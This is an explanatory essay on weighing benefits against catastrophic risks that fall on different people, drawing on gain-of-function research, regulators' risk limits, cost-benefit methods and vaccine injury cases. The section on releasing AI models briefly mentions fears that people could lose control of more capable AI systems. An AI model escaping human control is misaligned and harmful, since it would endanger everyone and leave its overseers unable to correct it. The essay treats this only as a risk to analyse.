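# Comparing benefits and catastrophic risks that fall on different people

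## When do benefits and risks fall on different people?

Risk-benefit analysis compares the good an action may do with the harm it may do. The comparison is easiest when the benefit and the risk fall on the same person. A patient with a failing heart valve who agrees to open-heart surgery may die during the operation, but gains years of life if it succeeds. The patient hears the odds, can refuse, and puts almost nobody else in danger.

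Suppose scientists in a laboratory alter an influenza virus so that it spreads more easily, hoping to design a vaccine before a similar strain arises naturally. An accident could start an epidemic that kills people in countries the vaccine would never have reached. Those people bear part of the risk and get none of the benefit, and the scientists never asked them to accept that risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, describes two standards. Conventional risk analysis uses a collectivist standard, which accepts an option if its total benefits exceed its total risks. Clinical medicine uses an individualist standard, which requires the benefit to each person to exceed the risk to that person. Surgery can meet both standards. The laboratory may meet the collectivist standard, but it fails the individualist one because some of the people it endangers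 gain nothing. To Hansson, both standards seem to have arisen from habit in their fields, with little argument for either. The two fields are less distinct than this suggests, however. *Gain-of-Function Research*, by the bioethicist Selgelid (2016), quotes the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for research on human subjects, which allows benefits to society to count alongside benefits to the subject. But research subjects have volunteered, unlike the people far away whom the laboratory could harm.

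### Basic terms

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an outcome is. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Selgelid illustrates the formula with an invented choice about whether to do risky research on H5N1, a bird influenza virus. Without the research, there is a 10 percent chance that the virus evolves into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 million, or 10 million lives. With the research, there is a 50 percent chance that scientists find better control measures, which would cut the toll of a natural pandemic to 40 million. This lowers expected deaths from a natural pandemic to 7 million, but laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse add 2.66 million, for a total of 9.66 million. Someone who chooses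 by expected value alone would do the research.

That decision depends on netting, which means subtracting the expected harm to some people from the expected benefit to others. Here the research prevents 3 million expected deaths and causes 2.66 million, for a net gain of 340,000 lives. The net gain would be the same even if most of the people saved lived in rich countries with large vaccine stocks and most of those who died lived elsewhere.

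Selgelid's example also includes a tail risk, a very unlikely outcome that would do great harm. More than half of the expected added deaths (1.5 million of the 2.66 million) come from a single outcome with a probability of 0.06 percent, in which a strain worse than any that nature would have produced kills 2.5 billion people. If that probability were 0.08 percent, the research would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that finely, so whether such research saves lives on balance depends on a number that is close to a guess.

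Regulators of dangerous industries use two further measures. Individual risk is the chance that an activity kills or harms a particular person, usually within a year. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills at least a given number of people. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses "societal risk" more broadly to also include the loss of plant and land and the political shock of a major accident.

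An individual risk only makes sense for a stated group. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average of one in twenty million is no use to somebody about to launch off a hill, because their own risk is far higher. Individual risk also doesn't depend on how many people share it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a car with a fault that gives each driver a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year. The fault causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year if 1,000 people buy the car and 100 if 10 million do, although each driver's risk is the same.

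Expected deaths leave out whether people die one at a time or together. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a hundred. Both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. Over fifty years, the first has about a 40 percent chance of killing somebody and the second about a 0.5 percent chance, but an accident in the second would be a national disaster. Dutch policy on hazardous plants gives large accidents more weight than expected deaths do. Under its reference line for societal risk, an accident that kills ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely.

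### Diffuse and concentrated risks

A risk is diffuse when many people each bear a small part of it, and concentrated when a few people bear a large part. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman able to fix it, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and venting the gas leads to 10. Hansson holds that a rational manager may nevertheless spare the repairman, to avoid treating one person unfairly.

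How strong the neighbours' case looks depends on when we judge it. Judging an act ex ante means looking at each person's prospects beforehand, when every neighbour has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving and the repairman will probably die. Judging it ex post means looking at how people actually end up, which includes about ten dead neighbours.

Besides falling on a fixed group, risk can be concentrated in one rare event that harms many people at once. Hansson's figures for the neighbours don't settle whether the risk is concentrated in this way. If each neighbour's fate is independent of the others', venting the gas will almost certainly kill between three and twenty people. If instead there is a 0.001 chance that the wind blows the gas over the whole neighbourhood and kills everyone, then by far the most likely result is no deaths, but otherwise all 10,000 neighbours die. Each neighbour's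 risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

A risk can be concentrated in one sense but not the other. A dam's risk is concentrated in both, since it threatens the people in one valley and would drown them in one flood. The risk from defective cars is spread across drivers and across time. The risk of a laboratory pandemic is diffuse in the first sense, because nearly everyone alive has a small chance of dying in it, but extremely concentrated in the second, because the deaths would come from a single event. People who call such a risk "small" usually mean each person's chance of dying, and people who call it "enormous" usually mean the event as a whole.

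### How the two groups come apart

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned in a decision into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold several roles, and a surgical patient holds all three. Accident statistics suggest that people tolerate far more danger when the roles coincide. According to TU Delft, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences used such statistics to propose limits on individual risk. The proposed limit is 1 in 100 a year for mountain climbing, which people choose and enjoy, and 1 in a million a year for living near a factory or a fuel station, which the committee classed as involuntary and without benefit. These figures are better evidence of what people have tolerated than of what is fair. Choice and benefit also decrease together across the committee's categories,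 so the limits do not show how much each matters.

Benefits and risks can fall differently on people of different ages and health even when everyone takes part. Vaccinating boys against rubella, for example, mainly protects unborn children, for whom the infection is most dangerous. The same added risk also makes a larger proportional difference to young people. According to HSE figures from around 1990, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 had about a 1 in 65 chance. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore raises the younger man's chance of dying by about 11 percent and the older man's by less than 1 percent. A measure against a disease that mostly kills old people can have a large average benefit even if its risks outweigh its benefits for the young.

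In the most familiar cases, who bears the risk depends on where people live. HSE notes that a dam puts people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits, and that water overtopping a dam in northern Italy killed more than 2,000 people in 1963. Hansson gives the example of a factory in Sweden whose profits help the whole country but whose pollution harms the health of people in the neighbourhood. These physical hazards fade with distance, so Dutch regulators can draw lines of equal individual risk on a map around a plant. The risk from infection can't be mapped this way. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that because influenza spreads globally, countries need to agree on which risks are acceptable.

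Selgelid quotes the bioethicist Alta Charo, who expects the benefits of research on dangerous pathogens to go disproportionately to richer people and richer countries, because they have better access to health care. The lack of hospitals and vaccines that keeps a poor country from benefiting would also make an outbreak deadlier there. Selgelid concludes that, as a matter of justice, research becomes less acceptable the more its risks fall on people unlikely to benefit, and the more its victims go uncompensated.

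When society regulates a risk, HSE observes, the people who bear it no longer judge whether it is acceptable. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) therefore defines a "tolerable" risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with for certain benefits, though some individuals may still object. This standard relies on institutions that represent the people at risk. A parliament can claim to represent the residents below a dam but not foreigners whom an escaped virus might kill. Decisions within science have often involved even fewer people. The microbiologist David Relman, whom Selgelid quotes, called it unethical to put so many members of the public at risk and then consult only scientists.

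Benefits and risks can fall on different generations, and either can come first. HSE mentions arrangements that lower risk now but raise it for people not yet born. Research on pathogens may do the reverse, since an accident could happen today while the useful knowledge arrives decades later. Selgelid notes that adding up benefits and risks across time then requires a discount rate, the rate at which a future benefit counts for less than a present one, and that measuring risk cannot determine that rate.

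### Vaccines, gain-of-function research and AI

The difficulty of these comparisons also depends on whether anyone can measure the harm. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five extra people in every thousand exposed. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises leukaemia cases from ten to fifteen, which shows up in the statistics although nobody can tell which patients the chemical harmed. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase indistinguishable from chance. The difficulty depends on reversibility too, meaning both whether people can stop the activity and whether the harm then stops.

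| | Who gains | Who faces the risk | Measurement of the harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Recipients, and people they would otherwise infect | Mostly recipients | Good, once many people have had the vaccine | Programmes can stop; some injuries are permanent |
| Gain-of-function research | Scientists, and people with access to any resulting medicine or warning | Potentially anyone, anywhere | Poor; estimates lie far apart | None once a virus spreads widely |
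| Release of an AI model | Developers, users and their customers | Users, targets of misuse, and in the worst scenarios everyone | Partial for everyday harms, very poor for catastrophes | Possible for a hosted service, not for downloaded copies |

Vaccination is the case most like surgery, because most recipients gain from their own dose. They also protect people who cannot have the vaccine by passing on fewer infections. But people in little danger from the disease accept the risk of side effects largely for the sake of others. In rare cases the live oral polio vaccine paralyses a recipient, or someone who catches the weakened virus from a recipient. Health authorities can count such injuries because many people take the same product, and because some of the injuries, like the cancer from Hansson's first chemical, are otherwise rare. They can also withdraw the vaccine, but this does not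 help people who are already paralysed.

Gain-of-function experiments are expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Defenders say that this research helps scientists spot dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani dispute both benefits and argue that safer methods would achieve more. Selgelid reports estimates of the danger that range from as much as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year to one pandemic in 33 billion years. The firm that the US government hired to assess the research planned to describe the benefits without quantifying them, because data were lacking. An escape could not be undone, and Lipsitch and Galvani cite the influenza strain that began circulating in 1977, which researchers think came from a laboratory accident and which caused illness around the world until 2009.

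A company can release an AI model by running it on its own computers and selling access, or by publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Either way, users benefit, as do the businesses that build on the model. Some of the harm falls on users too, when they rely on bad advice, but the target of a fraud or a cyberattack may never have used the model. Some researchers also fear that people could lose control of much more capable systems, which would endanger everyone alive and later generations. Police reports and security investigations give a partial count of the everyday harms, but there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate a rate. The form of release matters because a company can switch off a service that it hosts but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

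## How are gains and losses to different people added up?

Economists, philosophers and safety regulators use different rules to decide whether a gain to some people justifies a risk to others, and these rules can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a government programme would save 100 lives a year among 10 million people but expose 5 million others, who gain nothing from it, to a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1 million of them. The expected number of deaths from the disaster is 1 million ÷ 100,000, or 10 a year. If the disaster happens, an exposed person has a 1 in 5 chance of dying, so their risk of dying in it is 2 in a million a year.

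### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis expresses the effects of a decision in money and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The UK government sets out the steps for its officials in *The Green Book* (2026). They start by stating the objective and what would happen without any new action. They then draw up a long list of options and drop those that would miss the objective. For each remaining option, they estimate the costs and benefits over its lifetime, in pounds where possible. They remove the effect of inflation and discount later costs and benefits. They also raise the cost estimates and lower the benefit estimates, because planners tend to be too optimistic. Subtracting costs from benefits gives the option's net present social value. Finally, officials calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption must change before the option stops being worthwhile.

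Deaths enter the calculation through the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people would together pay for reductions in risk that prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of a person who would pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so their VSL is $10 million.

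In the 1960s and 1970s analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead, which left out most of what a life is worth to family and friends. The department now relies on studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. In 2013 it averaged the estimates from nine of these studies and rejected two others, of about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives the current figure as $14.2 million.

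This is a price for small changes in risk. The department warns that willingness to pay stops rising in proportion to the risk once the payment is a large part of someone's income. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily agree to die for $10 million. The UK government likewise tells officials not to use its equivalent figure in emergencies and rescues.

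If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the invented programme has benefits of $1.42 billion a year and expected losses of $142 million. The net gain is about $1.28 billion a year, before running costs. This gain would fall to zero if the chance of the disaster were 1 in 10,000 (the switching value), ten times the assumed chance, because expected deaths would then equal the 100 lives saved.

Before doing this arithmetic, officials decide whose deaths count and whether every death counts the same. *The Green Book* defines social value as value to UK residents, so a strict reading would leave the 5 million exposed people out of the sum if they lived abroad. The Department of Transportation uses one value per life regardless of age or income. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, proposed in 2023 to double the value for children, and a notice in the Federal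 Register (2026) cites a comment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that there was "no sound rationale" for this. Even if all the exposed people were children, doubling the value would count the 10 expected deaths as 20, far fewer than the 100 lives saved.

### Hypothetical compensation

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that such a change would get unanimous support. The programme fails this test because it makes 5 million people less safe and gives them nothing in return. But nearly every road, power station and tax reform would fail it too, since somebody almost always loses a little.

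In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. In the example, each of the 10 million beneficiaries has their annual risk of death reduced by 1 in 100,000, a gain worth $142 at the American VSL. Each exposed person's extra risk of 2 in a million is a loss of $28.40. If every beneficiary paid $14.20, every exposed person could receive $28.40, and every beneficiary would still be $127.80 better off. The programme therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

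The Kaldor-Hicks test appealed to economists because one of them, Lionel Robbins, had argued that nobody could scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Kaldor and Hicks avoided that comparison by asking only how much money would change hands. Feldman notes that the imagined payments are transfers of goods or money, not of utility (satisfaction or well-being).

The most common objection is that people exposed to the risk are still worse off if nobody actually compensates them. Whether compensation would make the risk acceptable is a separate question about consent. Defenders reply that if a society adopts many such changes, the gains will spread and nearly everyone will benefit in the long run. This is plausible for a long series of small, unrelated gains and losses, but much less so if the same neighbourhood loses each time or if one of the losses is fatal.

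Compensating people for a risk also differs from compensating them for the harm itself. In the example, the beneficiaries would pay $142 million a year, which matches the losses only as a long-run average. If a disaster killed a million people, the losses at $14.2 million per death would be $14.2 trillion. The payments would take 100,000 years to cover that amount, and the people killed could not receive it.

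Poor people can also afford to pay less for the same safety. In the studies that the Department of Transportation reviewed, the VSL rises by about 0.5 to 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. At the upper figure, if the exposed people earn a sixth of what the beneficiaries earn, the loss to each of them falls from $28.40 to $4.73, and the programme looks better because the people it puts at risk are poor. Using one VSL for everyone prevents this, but it departs from the Kaldor-Hicks test because it values poor people's safety at more than they would pay for it.

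Lozada (2022), in *Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils…*, shows that the test's rankings can be intransitive, so a government that followed them could prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. One reason is that each change alters who owns what, and therefore how much people can afford to pay.

### Harsanyi's argument and Diamond's reply

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up utility itself. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces his argument to the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had shown that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some number, which they called utility.

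In 1953 Harsanyi sketched what economists now call the Impartial Observer Theorem. An observer must choose a policy for a society of n people without knowing which of them they will turn out to be, and has an equal chance of being each one. The observer's expected utility is then the average of everyone's:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

With a fixed population, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total. In the example, an observer with an equal chance of being any of the 15 million people would have a 100 in 15 million chance of being saved and a 10 in 15 million chance of being killed. This would lower the observer's yearly risk of death by 6 in a million, so they would choose the programme.

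Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, reached a similar result without the observer. This second theorem, the Social Aggregation Theorem, assumes that each person's preferences among gambles meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that society's preferences meet them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

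W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities because it can depend only on them, and both W and the utilities are averages weighted by probability. Equal weights require a further assumption beyond the theorem, such as that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone.

Critics question whether the utilities in the theorem measure well-being. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility to fit a person's choices among gambles. The utility of someone who dislikes gambling rises ever more slowly as their life gets better, but the theory doesn't show that this curve measures how good the life is. Harsanyi's formula may therefore add up something other than the well-being utilitarians care about.

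Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 to the assumption that society's choices must meet the same conditions as an individual's. If patients A and B have an equal claim to a single kidney, a hospital can give it to either one or toss a coin. If it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, the condition called independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it directly to A or B. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both patients a chance.

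Defenders of Harsanyi can include how a result came about in the description of the outcome. "A gets the kidney after a fair draw" might then be a better outcome than "A gets the kidney because the hospital picked A". This saves the condition, but describing the outcomes now involves deciding how much fairness is worth, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

Diamond's objection applies to the programme. Suppose a draw decided which 10 million people would benefit and which 5 million would be exposed. Expected deaths would not change, so Harsanyi's sum gives no reason to hold the draw. But before the draw, the programme would lower all 15 million people's risk of death by 6 in a million, the same as for the observer, so they would all have reason to vote for it, whereas without a draw the 5 million who are exposed have reason to vote against it. Few real programmes could hold such a draw,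 since governments don't choose by lot who lives below a dam.

### Equal risks and large disasters

The sum also does not reflect how equally people share a risk. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Keeney developed the concept of an equitable distribution of risk for projects such as power plants. A companion paper, *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), proves that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes.

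Two people are enough to show the conflict. In every row of this table, the expected number of deaths is one.

| | A's risk | B's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each faces an independent 50% risk | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin toss decides which one dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss decides whether both die | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

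Independent 50 percent risks are fairer than certain death for A, but they create a 25 percent chance that both people die. This holds generally. Let p be A's risk and q be B's, with the two independent and their sum s fixed. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the value that society gives to zero, one and two deaths. The expected value is

(1 − s)·u(0) + s·u(1) + pq·[u(0) + u(2) − 2u(1)]

The product pq is largest when the risks are equal. The bracket must therefore be positive for a society that prefers equal risks, which means that the society prefers an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. A society averse to catastrophes prefers the certain death. If the value of the outcome depends only on the number of deaths, as Keeney assumed, no society can both prefer equal risks and be averse to catastrophes.

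More people seem to want to avoid the catastrophe. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether people would rather accept the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of N, or expose all N people to independent risks of 1/N each. A majority showed aversion to catastrophe. But since nobody knows who the certain victim will be, everyone faces the same risk in both options, so people could give this answer without giving up any fairness in how the risk is shared beforehand.

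Keeney's proof also assumes that the risks are independent. A and B face the same equal risks in the third and fourth rows of the table, but in the third row exactly one of them will die, while in the fourth there is a 50% chance that both will. The independence assumption limits the relevance of Keeney's result to real disasters, so *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the analysis to linked risks.

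The exposed people in the invented programme face linked risks, as the factory's neighbours would if the wind blew the gas over all of them at once. In one year out of 100,000 a million people die, and in every other year nobody does. Suppose the government could spread the same exposure over all 15 million people, so that the disaster could strike anyone but still killed a million. Each person's risk from the disaster would be about 0.7 in a million. The risks would be more equal, and the disaster would be no more likely and no larger.

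Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished fairness in the risks people face (ex ante) from fairness in who dies (ex post). Ex post fairness is greatest in the rows of the table where both people share the same fate, so it can favour the catastrophe. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, set out six conditions of fairness for a society of two people and worked out which of them can hold at the same time.

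### Weights for people who are worse off

Analysts who want to keep the sum but care about who loses can multiply some people's gains and losses by a weight. If each death in the exposed group counts w times, the programme's yearly total is 100 − 10w lives, which is negative when w is above 10.

The UK government gives officials a formula for such weights:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

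The exponent is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person gets richer. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. If the beneficiaries are on the median income, the exposed people would get a weight of 10 only if they lived on about 17 percent of it.

Even then, analysts must be careful about which values they weight. The formula is meant to turn pounds into welfare, and a single VSL for everyone already values poor people's safety at more pounds than they would pay, so weighting it as well partly corrects for the same thing twice. Suppose analysts instead start from what the exposed people would pay, and that this is proportional to income. People on a sixth of the median income then have a sixth of the VSL and a weight of about 10.3, so each of their deaths counts about 1.7 times as much as a death among the beneficiaries, and the programme passes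 easily.

Officials in the UK must show weighted totals beside unweighted ones. In the United States, whether to use weights has become a political question. The White House budget office recommended them in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the manual for analysing regulations. The office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, calls the weights the most problematic part of the revision, because they would move the analysis away from a test of efficiency. But if analysts show both totals, readers interested only in efficiency can ignore the weighted one.

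Prioritarian weighting gives extra weight to people whose lives are going badly, whether or not they are poor. Its best-known advocate in policy analysis is the law professor Matthew Adler. In place of a sum of well-being it uses

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where g rises more and more slowly, as a square root does. Suppose well-being is simply years of life. The programme saves people who would otherwise die at 70, the disaster kills people at 30, and everyone else lives to 80. Each year the programme then adds 1,000 years of life and costs 500 expected years. With square roots, each person saved adds about 0.58 and each victim loses about 3.47, which makes the totals 58 and 35. Priority to those who die young narrows the programme's advantage but does not remove it.

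This calculation judges people ex post, by how long they actually live. An ex ante prioritarian would instead apply the square root to each person's life expectancy beforehand. A year of the programme changes anyone's life expectancy by less than an hour, so the weights hardly differ between people and the result is almost the same as the plain sum of years.

### Regulators' limits

Safety regulators often add up gains and losses but also set a limit on risk that no benefit can override. HSE describes three kinds of criteria and gives an objection to each. Equity-based criteria set a maximum risk for everybody, but they tend to rest on unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based criteria compare costs with benefits, but set no upper limit on risk. Technology-based criteria demand the best available controls, which could mean keeping a furniture workshop as clean as a medicine factory.

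HSE's framework uses all three. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear it for the good of society, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, those who create a risk must make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

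At 2 in a million, the exposed group's risk is one-fiftieth of the British limit for the public but twice the broadly acceptable level, so the government would have to look for ways to reduce it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of chemical sites, values a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentions a suggestion that operators near the limit should spend up to ten times the benefit. Halving the chance of the disaster would prevent 5 expected deaths a year, worth £8.25 million, so the duty could require spending up to £82.5 million a year. A risk this far below the limit would usually call for a smaller multiple, but HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that the judgment should also reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

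The Dutch limit is stricter, at 1 in a million a year. TU Delft calculates that constant exposure to that level of risk would shorten an average life by one day. The exposed people face twice that risk, so the programme meets the British limit on individual risk but not the Dutch one.

For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators use FN-curves, graphs of how often accidents kill N or more people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. Because it is based on one political decision about one place, HSE cautions that it may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in stadiums.

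A line through this point gives a limit for other numbers of deaths. HSE's guidance for inspectors assumes that an accident ten times as large must be ten times less likely, so the highest tolerable frequency for N deaths is 0.01 ÷ N a year. For a million deaths that is 1 in 100 million a year, and the programme's disaster is 1,000 times more likely. The Dutch reference line is 0.001 ÷ N², which for a million deaths gives 1 in a million billion a year. Nobody drew the line for events of this size, and nobody could show that an activity capable of killing a million people meets it.

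The British line gives no extra weight to large accidents, because it allows the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, from an accident of any size. The programme fails it because 10 expected deaths a year is far more than the line allows for one site. A thousand chemical plants that each just met the criterion for 50 deaths could together cause the same 10 expected deaths a year, and all of them would pass. Whether to hold a national programme to a limit meant for one factory or to one meant for a whole industry is a matter of judgment.

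Regulators have also been less strict with these lines than with individual limits. The inspectors' guidance reports that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and it recommends expected deaths as the main measure. It also says that HSE did not force companies to reduce a risk that was only societal. *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning*, by van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, describes Dutch planning rules from around 2010 that set a fixed limit for individual risk but required authorities only to justify changes in societal risk. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, older Dutch standards for flood defences rested largely on cost-benefit analysis and did not consider loss of life separately.

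Other European regulators plan for the worst accident they consider credible. The Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* explains that this method leaves less likely events out of the analysis. Whether a regulator demanded protection against a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths would therefore depend on whether it considered that disaster credible.

The rules differ most clearly in how likely the disaster could be before the programme failed:

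| Rule | Highest yearly chance of the disaster | Result at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto test | None | Fails |
| Netting, or Kaldor-Hicks with one VSL | 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Netting, with a weight of 20 on exposed people's deaths | 1 in 200,000 | Fails |
| British limit on individual risk | 1 in 2,000 | Passes |
| Dutch limit on individual risk | 1 in 200,000 | Fails |
| British 50-death criterion, extended | 1 in 100 million | Fails |
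| Dutch societal-risk line, extended | 1 in a million billion | Fails |

At a chance of 1 in 2,000, the programme would still meet the British individual limit although it would cause 500 expected deaths a year to save 100. The limit protects each person from a high risk, but when millions of people share the risk, a programme can meet the limit and still cause more deaths than it prevents. The extended societal-risk lines can reject a programme that does more good than harm, because they take no account of benefits. If the chance of the disaster were 1 in 50 million, the programme would save 100 lives a year, cause 0.02 expected deaths, and still fail the British line.

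## How do vaccine programmes trade harm to some against protection for others?

Vaccine programmes involve the same kind of calculation as the invented government programme, except that health authorities can measure most of the numbers. The few people a vaccine injures are rarely the ones who would have fallen seriously ill without it.

### Injuries among the people vaccinated

The United States licensed RotaShield in 1998 as the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* describes this condition as a bowel folding in on itself and becoming blocked. Doctors can usually treat it with an enema or surgery, but it can be fatal if untreated.

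Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception in the week after a dose even without the vaccine. The 15 reported cases were in line with that number, but most of the reports came from doctors who chose to send them, so there were probably many more cases, and 11 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. CDC advised doctors to postpone using the vaccine while it investigated. Two larger studies followed, and CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the result as one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. In October 1999 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

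At that rate, vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused 400 to 800 obstructions a year. Rotavirus put tens of thousands of American children in hospital each year, so a plain count of hospital stays would have favoured the vaccine. But few of those children died. *Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (Høeg and Kulldorff, 2026), a report by two US health officials, gives an average of 3.3 deaths a year, based on death certificates for 1999 to 2005, though older estimates are as high as several dozen. An obstruction is also more dangerous than a typical rotavirus infection, and doctors would have caused it in healthy infants.

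The balance of benefit and risk was very different in poor countries. Around 2000, rotavirus killed about 440,000 young children a year worldwide, or 34 for every 10,000 born, and nearly all of them lived where hospitals were scarce. A vaccine that prevented only half of these deaths would have saved 17 children in every 10,000, so it would have been worth using even if every extra bowel obstruction it caused had been fatal.

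ACIP was responsible only for American children, but once the manufacturer stopped selling RotaShield, no other country could choose it. Peter and Myers, summarising a 2001 workshop that reviewed the evidence, put the added risk at about 1 in 10,000 and wrote that a safe and effective vaccine was still needed because of the worldwide toll. Companies tested two successors on more than 60,000 infants each. Høeg and Kulldorff put the risk of obstruction from the newer vaccines at 1 or 2 per 100,000. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries in 2009. No reporting system counted the children who died of rotavirus for lack of a vaccine in the decade before that recommendation.

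With the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, the balance differed between people in one country and changed from month to month. In rare cases the vaccine caused blood clots together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. By 31 March 2021 the UK medicines regulator had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. This average of 4 cases per million doses concealed a steep difference by age. The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), by a Cambridge University group that studied how to explain risk, compared the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. These are its figures per 100,000 people when infections were as rare as in Britain in March 2021:

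| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Serious harms caused | Admissions prevented per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 71 |

If the five age groups were the same size, vaccinating all of them would prevent 33.8 admissions for every 3 serious harms. Weighing total harms against total benefits would therefore favour vaccinating everyone, although people in their twenties would be worse off.

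The vaccine's benefit depends on how much virus is circulating, while its harm stays the same. At the centre's medium level of infection, the vaccine would prevent 2.2 admissions among people in their twenties, twice the harm. If the benefit rises in proportion to infections, it equals the harm at an incidence of just under 3 per 10,000 people. The table assumes 2 per 10,000.

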